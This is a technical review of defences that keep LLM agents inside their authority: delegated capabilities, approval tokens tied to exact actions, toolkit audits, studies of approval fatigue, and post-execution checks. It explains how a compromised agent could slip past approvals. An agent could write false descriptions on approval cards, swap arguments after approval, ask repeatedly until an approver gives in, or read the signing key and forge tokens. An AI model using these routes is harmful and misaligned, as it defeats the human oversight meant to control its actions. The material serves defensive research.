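Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, keep capabilities in a table held by the monitor. Their main concern is confidential data leaking from one agent to another or to outsiders. Each entry records the holder, a purpose, the kinds of data that the holder may move, the permitted operations and destinations, the remaining depth, and whether anyone has revoked it. The monitor has four operations:

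- **Mint** creates the first capability from the user's task. Only trusted software can call it.
- **Delegate** creates a child if the parent is active and has depth remaining, and if the child's permissions all lie within the parent's.
- **Revoke** cancels a capability and everything delegated from it.
- **Authorize** allows an action if the caller is the holder, every detail of the action lies within the grant, and nobody has revoked the capability or any of its ancestors.

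In DelegateGuard, a child capability can cover fewer destinations than its parent. For example, an agent that may pay three suppliers could let another agent pay only one of them, Harlow. AgentCap doesn't allow this, because a child must have the same resource as its parent.

DelegateGuard writes purposes as paths. One purpose lies within another if it is the same path or continues that path after a slash, so "payments/harlow" lies within "payments", but "payroll" does not. This check would be weak alone, because an agent can declare any purpose. In tests, agents gained nothing by misstating their purpose, because the monitor checks data and destinations separately. DelegateGuard does not limit the number of calls or the amount, so it could restrict the agent to paying Harlow but would allow a second $500 payment.

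### How well the two systems worked

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo provided 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent 1,054. Each model attempted every task once with AgentCap and once without it.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
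|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

The reductions are large, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote the policies from descriptions of the benchmarks' tools and tasks, though they finalised them before the runs. A company can't always describe its agents' work so exactly in advance. The zeros are also partly due to GPT-5.4, since some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded under the same policies. Some of those attacks used tool arguments that the policies had left unprotected, and others only needed the model to write a particular reply, which no check on tool calls would stop.

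The benchmarks mostly test whether the policy rules catch bad calls, and there is much less evidence on binding and delegation. In separate scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to plant an instruction and three kinds of violation: sending data outside, expanding delegated authority, and acting after authority was revoked. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. As they acknowledge, any correct implementation would do the same, because every attack required an action outside the agent's current authority. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted the attacker's action in 42 and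 44 of the 45 cases. Those rates are weak evidence about current flagship models, but DelegateGuard's decisions don't depend on which model proposes the call.

In a harder test with longer conversations, DelegateGuard reduced the number of leaks from 38 to 9 across 45 attacked runs with Qwen. The agents also completed all 45 legitimate runs. All nine remaining leaks were in the code review workflow, where the agent was allowed to post comments that outsiders could read.

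The researchers also wrote 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's granted authority. Eighteen leaked data when nothing checked the calls, compared with three under DelegateGuard and three under a simple list of permitted destinations. In ten further cases, an agent acted after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them.

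Security depends as much on the first grant as on the checks that follow. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to that grant, 30 of the original 45 attacks succeeded.

### When the right caller is misled

Better binding would not have stopped the nine leaks in code review. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for any monitor that considers the caller, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of delegation, but ignores the content. If such a monitor allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one that contains a secret when those details are the same. They also tested a monitor that scans outgoing content for secrets. It stopped every leak in the 26 attacks but blocked four of five legitimate actions.

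Payments have the same weakness. An agent with a caller-bound token for paying Harlow could be tricked into putting confidential information in the payment's reference line, which Harlow can read. If the token covered all suppliers, a forged invoice would still work, because the right agent would be making the call with a valid token and the right key. To catch the fraud, the monitor would have to compare the account and amount in the call with the payment the manager approved.

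## How an approval is tied to one exact action

To compare a call with the payment the manager approved, the monitor needs an approval token, which is a record, signed or held by a trusted component, that a reviewer approved one exact action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) notes that 15 of the 21 production systems surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) already pause for approval in some form. A pause alone doesn't show what the reviewer approved, or that the approval came from the reviewer.

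### Two conditions for a valid approval

Kodathala and colleagues say that an approval protects an action only if it meets two conditions:

- **Independence:** someone who has taken control of the agent still cannot produce the approval.
- **Binding:** the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

If the agent asks "Pay Harlow $500?" in its own chat window and accepts any "yes" typed there, the approval fails the independence condition, because the agent can type in that window too. A one-time code sent to the manager's phone is harder for the agent to produce. But if the code only unlocks the session, the approval fails the binding condition, because the agent could use the code for a different payment.

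European payment law has required something similar for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the bank to show the payer the amount and payee of any online payment that needs strong authentication, and to generate a code specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, and the bank may accept the code only once. The regulation also requires that a breach of one authentication element, such as a password, does not compromise the others. A replacement for the directive behind these rules is close to adoption, but The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that most of it will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

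The European code covers only the amount and the payee. An agent can also do harm through other arguments, such as the reference line, so an approval for an agent has to cover every argument.

### One standard way to write the payment

Programs can write the same payment in many ways. One might put the amount before the account, and another might write 500 as 500.0. A canonical form is one standard way of writing an action, and a digest is a short hash computed from that form. Two programs that put the same payment in canonical form get the same digest, but changing the account number changes the digest.

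ASU (Agent Step-Up), the approval gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, converts each call into a descriptor, Δ. The descriptor contains the tool, the kind of effect, every argument and its type, everyone and everything the action would reach, the user, the agent, the session, and the times of issue and expiry. The digest is

*h* = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)),

where JCS is a published standard for writing structured data in one fixed way, and SHA-256 is a common hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

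The difficult part is deciding which differences matter. If the canonical form preserves too many, the gateway will refuse a harmless call because of its formatting. If it removes too many, two different actions will have the same digest. For example, removing spaces from Harlow's account number is safe, but removing leading zeros could turn it into somebody else's. Kodathala and colleagues describe several difficult cases:

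- **Paths.** A file can have several names, and a name can later point to a different file. ASU writes every path in full and follows links to the real file, but it can follow them only when the action runs on the gateway's own machine.
- **Numbers.** Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also ties approvals to a digest, but it writes decimal numbers in Python's format. For three of five sample numbers, a checker written in another language would compute a different digest. This would block a valid action, but would not let a bad one through.
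- **Extra recipients.** A call can name recipients in more than one argument. ASU treats every recipient, account, web address and path as a target, and refuses any argument that the tool's definition does not list. It also allows only one amount per call, so that it never has to decide how several amounts combine.

### The Harlow payment in ASU

With ASU, the payment goes through seven steps:

1. The agent sends the call to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine and holds the payment credentials.
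2. The gateway builds Δ and computes *h*.
3. The gateway checks the company's policy, which might require approval for a new payee or a large amount. If so, it stores Δ and sends the agent only an identifier for the pending approval.
4. The manager opens the approval page on a phone. The page comes directly from the gateway and shows a card with the amount, the account and every other argument.
5. The manager approves, and the phone signs a challenge with a passkey, a private key that belongs to the manager and that the agent can't reach.
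6. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt. Anyone with the manager's public key can verify it later.
7. The agent sends the identifier back. The gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the stored Δ.

The challenge in step 5 is

*c* = SHA-256(JCS({tag, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*})),

where the tag identifies the protocol version, *id* identifies the approval and *n* is a random value for this approval only. If the manager also allows similar payments in future, *g* is the digest of that standing permission. Otherwise it is empty. Since *h* is part of the challenge, the signature covers every detail in the descriptor.

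Suppose the manager approves the payment and the agent then resubmits the call with a fraudster's account number. The new digest does not match *h*, so the gateway returns an "effect mismatch" error at step 7 and no money moves. If the agent sends only the identifier, the gateway pays Harlow, because it executes the action it stored. Without this protection, the agent could redirect the money after approval, and Kodathala and colleagues found toolkits in use that allow such changes. The agent can still make a new call to pay the fraudster's account, but if that call needs approval, the manager will see a new card.

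Marking the approval as used prevents the agent from running the payment twice with one approval. But if the provider's reply gets lost, the gateway still cannot determine whether the provider made the payment.

In ASU, a standing permission can let the agent choose the text of a message and an amount up to a cap, but never the recipient or account. It also has an expiry and limits on the number of uses and the total spent. The manager has no reason to grant one for a single payment.

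### What the reviewer reads

If the fraudster's account is in the call from the start, the digests match at every step, so the manager can catch the fraud only by noticing the wrong account on the card.

It therefore matters who writes the card. In some designs, the agent describes the action to the reviewer. A compromised agent can write "Pay Harlow Paper $500" above a call that pays someone else. The manager approves, the phone signs the digest of the real call, and the gateway pays the fraudster with a valid signature on file. An agent that isn't malicious can cause the same result if a forged invoice misleads it.

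In trusted rendering, trusted software builds the card from the action itself. ASU lists every recipient in the title and flags first-time recipients. It shows each value with its type, so that different actions never produce identical cards. It also makes hidden characters visible. It puts argument names chosen by the agent in a separate section so that reviewers don't mistake them for the gateway's own labels, and it collapses the agent's explanation under a warning that it may be false.

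An approval prompt can be accurate but uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

### What the proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues checked a model of ASU in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. In the model, the attacker controls the agent, chooses every call and explanation, and sees everything the gateway returns. The main result is that if Δ runs under approval *id*, the user approved Δ for that *id* beforehand. It depends on three assumptions, and when the researchers removed any one of them, Tamarin found an attack:

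- The reviewer decides from the card's trusted fields. Otherwise, the reviewer may believe the agent's explanation and approve a different payment.
- Only the reviewer can register the first passkey. Otherwise, the agent could approve its own calls.
- The approval page is honest. The phone's authenticator does not display what it signs, so a dishonest page could show one payment and obtain a signature for another.

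The proof that each approval works at most once doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. Kodathala and colleagues checked 53 statements, and all had the expected result, including those about weaker designs that they expected to fail. The proofs cover the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it, and they can't show that a person will read the card.

### Tests with simulated approvers

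Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a compromised agent tried to misuse nine approval designs. The approvers were simple programs with assumed error rates, not human subjects.

The clearest results concern changes after approval. When an approval covered only the session, the agent could always alter the arguments, reuse the approval or extend a standing permission to a new recipient. ASU stopped all of these attempts. Kodathala and colleagues say they expected these results, since an approval that doesn't name the action can be used for another. The trials mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

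The researchers also replayed 609 pairs from AgentDojo, each with a user task and a planted instruction. This time, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with two simulated approvers.

| What the approver sees | Approver compares the action shown with the task | Approver believes the agent's text if it is shown |
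|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Full card on the agent's machine | 3% | 54% |
| Full card on a phone (ASU) | 3% | 54% |
| ASU without the agent's explanation | 3% | 5% |

The approver in the middle column is better than any person because it compares the whole card with the correct one and never makes a mistake. The remaining 3% were actions, such as fetching a web page, that the policy allowed without approval. The results in the right-hand column are a good reason to leave the agent's explanation off the card, because the accurate details beside it don't help an approver who believes the explanation.

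The phone made no measurable difference in the scripted trials. ASU and a trusted card on the agent's own machine gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because ASU offered standing permissions. However, no test compromised the display on the agent's machine, which is the case where a separate phone should help most. The phone also provides a signature that an auditor can check, a benefit the attack rates don't measure.

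ASU was much less effective at stopping an agent from winning approval by asking repeatedly. It allows one pending card per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver that sometimes misses details, down from 100% without them. These figures depend on the assumed error rates, but an approver who sometimes misses details will eventually miss one if the agent asks often enough.

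### Language models as approvers

Some companies now use a language model to approve or refuse an agent's actions. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 current models from nine vendors 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card, and every model improved. In one request, the agent added a recipient to an email and left that person out of its description. All 15 models approved this request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

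The models refused none of the harmless requests when they saw the description, but refused 16% when they saw the card. Of the 103 refusals, 88 objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. A more detailed card could still cause extra refusals, because it gives an approver more to object to.

Unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent's text, these models were not misled by the explanation when they also saw the card. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The test used only 34 requests, all written by the researchers, so these rates are a rough guide to how the models would do in a real company.

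### How people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to refuse when they stop to read.

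Anthropic also describes an experiment in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt partway through a coding session. Of 1,053 paid testers, only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

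Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and might have been more careful with their own data. But only a very large difference in care would make 13.6% adequate protection for an irreversible action. The classifier isn't adequate alone either. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with synthetic attacks, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

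Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the tendency to stop paying close attention after many prompts. Experience and caution elsewhere don't seem to prevent it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who did not. The survey can't show why, and people may misreport their habits.

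People outside the software industry also approve things they did not ask for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the prompts for those seven. Another group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third of those who decided on every action let it buy an unrequested $25 lounge pass.

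### Making approvals worth asking for

One remedy is to request approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a monitor that sends a reviewer five requests a day can be safer than one that sends 500, because a tired reviewer may approve a dangerous request. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off with a reviewer who becomes more likely to approve after each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway prompted the reviewer about everything, 62% when it never did, and 31% when it did so only about amounts and new payees. The ranking of these policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the gap between 35% and 31% isn't strong evidence for prompting less. Most of the successful attacks under the 31% policy were actions that it allowed without review.

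The remaining prompts should put the important details where people look. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 31.8% said they checked the file named in a request, and 25.2% focused on the command or title. For the Harlow payment, the account and amount should therefore go at the top of the card. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect exact code changes were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

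A company can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing known-bad requests into the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this, along with a maximum number of approvals per hour. A reviewer who approves a fake payment to an unknown account needs fewer requests or a better card. Some agent toolkits let the reviewer edit a request. If the manager changes the amount to $450, the gateway must build a new descriptor and have the manager sign its digest, because the old approval covers only the $500 request.

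### Limiting what an approver can approve

Every approver makes mistakes, so it helps to limit what a mistaken approval can do. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks who may see each piece of data and how far the agent can trust it. When a call breaks a rule, the monitor can send an approver a request for an exception. The approver may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The operator gives each approver a mandate in advance that lists the kinds of exception it may grant, including which recipients it may approve.

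Each approval in APPA applies to one exact call and does not relax the rules for later calls. The monitor uses up the approval when it sends the call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even an attacker who controls everything the agent reads cannot make the monitor send a call that breaks a rule on releasing data, unless an approver's mandate covers that exception. The proof relies on the operator having described the tools correctly and on the monitor's code being sound.

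In tests with three models, APPA recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 runs. Those tests measured the whole system, so they don't show how much the mandates contributed. An approver can still make a mistake within its mandate. If a company used mandates for payments, a model that could approve payments only to accounts in the supplier directory might still approve a second $500 payment to Harlow.

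## How often approvals fail to cover what is executed

ASU runs only the action that the manager approved. Many agent products do not guarantee this. Published tests and security advisories document a range of failures, but they do not show how often approvals fail in ordinary use.

### An audit of ten agent toolkits

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the toolkits that developers use to run agents and carry out their tool calls. For nine of them, they wrote a test program and replaced the language model with a stub, so that the results depended only on the toolkit. They then checked whether anyone could change a call between approval and execution. The grade depends on how much access the change requires:

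- **Pass:** a program that can resume the paused run cannot change what executes, and neither can one that can edit the toolkit's stored record of the run.
- **Partial:** a program that can edit the stored record can change what executes, but one that can only resume the run cannot.
- **Fail:** any program that can resume the run can change what executes.

Of the eight approval mechanisms the researchers could measure, three passed, one was partial and four failed. They did not count it as a failure when an approver edited the arguments before approving.

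| Mechanism | Result | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Rejected a resumed run whose arguments had changed |
| AutoGen's code approval | Pass | Ran exactly the code that the approver saw |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | Kept the arguments on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | Rejected five mismatched confirmations, but used arguments altered in its session store |
| LangGraph | Fail | Ran whatever arguments the saved run contained when it resumed |
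| Agno | Fail | Did the same as LangGraph |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Took the arguments from a message history that the caller supplied |
| CrewAI's tool hook | Fail (low severity) | Let a later hook change arguments that an earlier hook had approved |

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on LangGraph and pauses for the manager to approve the Harlow payment. A program with access to the saved run can replace Harlow's account number and resume the run with the word "approve". LangGraph then sends the $500 to the new account.

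A pass means only that the approved call cannot change. The approver may still not know what the call does. MCP lets a server ask the user a question through a form, and the software development kit forwards whatever text the server writes. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both payments went through after the user's side answered "accept".

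Known flaws can also persist in later versions. Arun Kumar described the Agno problem in versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested.

The audit has large gaps. Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, three widely used proprietary coding agents, but did not run them. They only read the code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and smolagents has no approval mechanism to test. The grades also describe each toolkit's documented mechanism, so a company that lets only a trusted service resume runs could use LangGraph without exposing payments to this attack. The four failures out of eight therefore show that developers can't assume a toolkit's approval step protects the arguments, but not that half of all approvals go wrong.

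### Seventeen fixed flaws

Security advisories are better evidence that these failures reach finished products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 of them from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Each describes a flaw, since fixed by the vendor, that allowed a lasting effect beyond what a user or operator had permitted. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories, and left out forged approvals and actions that ran without approval.

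In 12 cases, the approval never covered the effect, even though nothing changed after it was given. For example, an installation dialog in Cursor showed a command but hid its arguments, so the command the user approved ran with arguments they had not seen. Cursor fixed this by showing the arguments.

In the other five, something changed between approval and execution. An OpenClaw user could approve the command `sh ./script.sh`, which runs a script, and another process could then rewrite the script, so the same command would do something else. OpenClaw's fix compares the script with a snapshot taken at approval.

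A digest of the command alone would not have caught the rewritten script, because the command's text was identical. The approval depended on a premise (a fact outside the request), in this case the script's content. The Harlow payment would have the same weakness if the approved call said "pay the account on file for Harlow" and someone then edited the supplier directory. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, which checks the approval and its premises again as the action takes effect.

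The 17 advisories show that these flaws occur, but give no failure rate. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, perhaps because it had more flaws or because its developers report them more openly. The selection covers only flaws that somebody found, fixed and published. Some classifications are debatable. A language model that applied the same rules to 21 candidate advisories agreed with Santos-Grueiro on whether to include 18 of them.

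### Mismatches during harmless tasks

In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested whether approvals fail even without an attack. Wang gave Claude Code harmless tasks, with no malicious instructions in anything it read, and logged every tool call. All runs used one version of Claude Code and one model.

Wang wrote the policy that determines whether a run counts as a mismatch. Under this policy, a permission applies only to the agent and session that received it, unless the settings extend it. It covers the effects named in its text and those the command directly produces. For each test, Wang also specified in advance one effect that the permission did not cover.

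In symbols, let *G* be the permission and *c* a later call. There is a mismatch if Claude Code runs *c* without asking again and either

¬*D*(*G*, *c*) or *E*(*c*, *σ*) ⊈ *P*(*G*, *c*).

*D*(*G*, *c*) is true when the permission *G* admits the call *c*. *σ* is the state of the computer when *c* runs, *E*(*c*, *σ*) is the set of effects that follow, and *P*(*G*, *c*) is the set of effects that *G* allows. The first condition describes a call that should not have run, and the second describes a permitted call that had effects beyond those allowed.

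Wang tested six kinds of mismatch, one of them in two ways:

| Kind | What happened in a mismatch | Runs with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command started a script that read a file the permission did not name | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | An approved commit included an extra file | 9 of 20 |
| Temporal | A new session used a permission meant to represent one from an earlier session | 20 of 20 |
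| Delegation | A subagent, a helper started by the main agent, used the main agent's permission | 18 of 19 |
| Tool, by switching tools | The agent could fetch pages from one website, and used the command line to reach a different address | 0 of 19 |
| Tool, by switching programs | The approved command name started a different program, which changed a file | 20 of 20 |
| Semantic | The description of a command did not mention the file it touched | 2 of 20 |

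Some of these results follow almost directly from the policy. Claude Code's saved permissions do not record a session, so a new session can use them, which may be what someone who chooses "always allow" wants. In the delegation test, Wang counts the subagent running the script as a mismatch, even though the user had told the main agent to delegate it. Wang acknowledges that the session and agent limits are a research choice and that no operator was asked what they meant to permit.

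The program-switching test is harder to dismiss. The permission covered `cat`, the standard command for displaying a file. Wang placed another program with the same name where the computer would find it first, and that program also wrote to a file. In one run, the model decided not to write anything because it reasoned that it should not use a permission to read as a way to write, but the false `cat` had already changed the file.

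### How a hook widened an approved commit

The argument test concerned a commit, which saves a set of changes to a code repository. Git normally includes only the changes that someone has staged, meaning selected for the commit. Wang's test went as follows:

1. The settings permitted one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`.
2. The repository contained a source file and a file of scratch notes. The notes had a new edit that nobody had staged.
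3. Wang had installed a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit. It ran `git add -A`, which stages every changed file.
4. The agent worked on its coding task and tried to commit the result.

In nine of the 20 runs (45%), the agent's commit went through, and all nine commits included the scratch notes. Eight used the approved command exactly. The ninth added a harmless command to the end, which Claude Code also accepted.

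In ten other runs, the agent tried a narrower commit, such as one limited to the source file, and Claude Code refused because the command's text did not match the permission. In the remaining run, the agent never tried to commit. The text check therefore blocked the more careful commits and allowed the one that included the notes. The hook widened the commit every time the agent used the approved wording, so the 45% measures how often the agent used that wording.

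With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 66%, assuming the runs were independent. They may not have been, because every run also loaded extra instructions from plugins and a summary of an earlier session. More importantly, Wang built the repository so that the command would do more than the approval covered. Wang says such hooks are common, but the test can't show how many real repositories have one or how often it adds something the owner wants to keep out. An extra file in a local commit is usually easy to remove, but if the file contains a password and the agent publishes the commit, the disclosure is irreversible.

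Wang tried to repeat the work on Codex CLI but could not find a point where its scriptable mode checked individual calls for approval. The results therefore apply only to Claude Code.

### What a seven-field token could and could not stop

Wang then built an approval token that binds a permission to seven fields:

token = HMAC*ₖ*(person, agent, session, tool, SHA-256(arguments), scope, expiry).

HMAC is a keyed hash that only someone with the secret key *k* can compute. The scope is the text of the permission rule. A rule can cover many commands that nobody has written yet, so in practice the arguments field holds a hash of the rule's text. Before each call, a guard program finds a rule that covers the call, computes the token from the current agent and session, and blocks the call if no stored token matches.

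Wang tested the guard by replaying the recorded calls from 118 runs, not including the program-switching runs, which came later. Delegation mismatches fell from 18 of 19 to none because the subagent's identity did not match the token. Temporal mismatches fell from 20 of 20 to none because the session did not match. However, in the temporal test Wang put a made-up session identifier in the token, because Claude Code had no earlier session to record.

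In six further live runs, three for each kind, the guard blocked every such call. The agent did not finish its task in any of these runs, so the tests do not show whether the guard can allow legitimate delegation while blocking the rest.

The token did not reduce the scope mismatches, which stayed at 20 of 20. Argument mismatches fell only from nine to eight. The guard stopped the commit with a command added to the end, because it required the exact text. The other eight commits matched the permission in every field, so the guard computed *D*(*G*, *c*) as true. The extra file appeared in *E*(*c*, *σ*), which the guard never examines. In one live run, the guard approved the exact commit command and the hook added the notes again.

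Adding more fields from the call would not help, because the agent made exactly the call that the permission allowed. Checking whether the computer had changed since the approval would not help either, because the hook was there from the start. Wang suggests analysing hooks and scripts before granting permission, but did not build this.

The prototype also keeps the secret key in a file that the agent's user account can read. An agent that found the key could create its own tokens, so the prototype fails Kodathala and colleagues' independence condition.

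### Checking the result before saving it

A monitor can catch an unexpected effect by running the action provisionally and inspecting what it did. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system called EffectMatch that does this. Before the action runs, the application states the approved outcome *A*, a list of every change that the action may leave behind. EffectMatch then collects the actual changes *E* and classifies the result:

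- **Exact:** EffectMatch can establish that it has seen every relevant change, and *E* = *A*.
- **Diverged:** it has seen every relevant change, and *E* ≠ *A*.
- **Indeterminate:** it cannot establish that it has seen every relevant change.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". A trigger, which is a rule the database runs automatically when data changes, also inserts a notification. The agent's command is correct and the database reports success. EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction, which the database can still cancel, and records the writes to both tables, one invoice update and one notification. *A* contains only the update, so EffectMatch cancels the transaction. The invoice stays pending and no notification remains.

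The trigger changes the invoice, just as the hook changed the commit. Zhang and colleagues did not test Git hooks, but the same comparison could detect the scratch notes if a trusted program checked the commit's contents before accepting it.

Zhang and colleagues first tested three database tasks. They worked out the correct results from each request and the starting data, then introduced extra writes, missing rows and altered values. EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs and saved all nine correct ones. A rule that inspected only the submitted command allowed all 27 faulty runs because the faults were not visible in the command. It did block unapproved writes that appeared there.

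On 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 117 results that differed from the approved outcome and saved all 36 correct ones. It also accepted runs with a repeated or missing step if the final state was still right. In a larger test of 206 tasks, cancelling a task whenever a tool reported an error blocked 21 of 618 correct runs, all 21 of them runs in which the agent had recovered from an earlier error. EffectMatch saved all 618. The researchers took the approved outcome for this larger test from a previous correct run, so it tests how well EffectMatch compares outcomes, not whether anyone can write the approved outcome in advance.

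Writing *A* is the main practical difficulty. A developer who asks an agent to reorganise code usually can't list every line that should change, although an accountant can say which field should change when the company pays an invoice. EffectMatch also has to detect every relevant write. When Zhang and colleagues hid the extra write from the comparison, the system saved the wrong result in all 20 runs.

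Delay is a smaller problem. The full process added about a millisecond to a typical business task. In a separate database test, checking that no write could go unobserved raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

### Actions with no preview

EffectMatch can prevent a bad result only if the sink lets it hold the change back. Databases can do this with transactions, and some services let a program create a draft and publish it later. Many outside services offer neither. For those, EffectMatch can restrict the request before sending it, then read the result. If the result is wrong, EffectMatch can stop later steps that depend on it, but cannot undo what has happened.

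Zhang and colleagues tested this with GitHub. After each of 40 requests, they changed an issue's title by another route. EffectMatch detected every mismatch when it read the issue back and blocked the next step each time, but the wrong titles stayed in place.

The Harlow payment involves both kinds of sink. The company's database can hold the change to "paid" until EffectMatch has checked it. The company cannot make the payment provider hold the transfer in the same way, so it can detect a wrong transfer only after the money has moved. If the provider's reply is lost and EffectMatch cannot determine what happened, it records the payment as indeterminate and does not resend it automatically.

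## Keeping one approval from being used twice

Never resending an uncertain payment protects the company's money, but it leaves Harlow unpaid if the first request didn't reach the provider. Agenra's quota has the same drawback, because a failed attempt still uses it up. Ideally, the agent could retry as often as needed and Harlow would still receive $500 exactly once.

### A fresh token for an old decision

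Single-use tokens seem to offer this, but Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe how one confirmed transfer of $500 can still happen twice. In the Harlow case, it would go like this:

1. The manager confirms the payment, and the issuer (the component that creates tokens) gives the agent a single-use token, *z*₁.
2. The agent presents *z*₁. The monitor marks it as spent, and the broker sends the request.
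3. The provider pays Harlow $500, but its reply never arrives.
4. The agent sees only a timeout, so it asks to make the payment again.
5. The issuer finds the manager's confirmation and creates a new token, *z*₂.
6. The monitor has no record of anyone spending *z*₂, so it accepts it. Harlow receives another $500.

Marking *z*₁ as spent wouldn't help here, because nobody tried to use it twice. The system has no record that both tokens came from one decision. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, which can happen without an attacker. It means issuing, admitting or carrying out an authorisation more often than it permits, even if each token works only once.

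### Defining the authorisation without the token

The system can't prevent this by refusing every repeated action, because the company may owe Harlow another $500 next month. It has to recognise the manager's decision. CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, defines an authorisation as

*α* = (*σ*, *eᵤ*, *b*), with *σ* = (*Pᵤ*, *h*₍c₎, *h*₍a₎, *R*).

Here *σ* is the action, which consists of the user whose authority the agent is using (*Pᵤ*), digests of the operation and its complete arguments (*h*₍c₎ and *h*₍a₎), and the target resource (*R*). The confirmation event, *eᵤ*, identifies the specific occasion when the manager said yes. The budget, *b*, is the number of permitted uses, which is 1 for the Harlow payment.

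The token isn't part of this definition. CapLease keeps a durable database of authorisations, called a ledger, that allows only one record for each pair (*σ*, *eᵤ*). When the agent asks again after the lost reply, the ledger returns the existing record and adds nothing to the budget. Next month's payment will have its own confirmation event, so it will get its own record.

The agent can't make a second payment by starting a new session or handing the job to another agent. CapLease stores the session and the executing agent separately from *α*, so changing them doesn't create a new authorisation. If an agent delegates the payment, the delegate's share comes out of the same budget.

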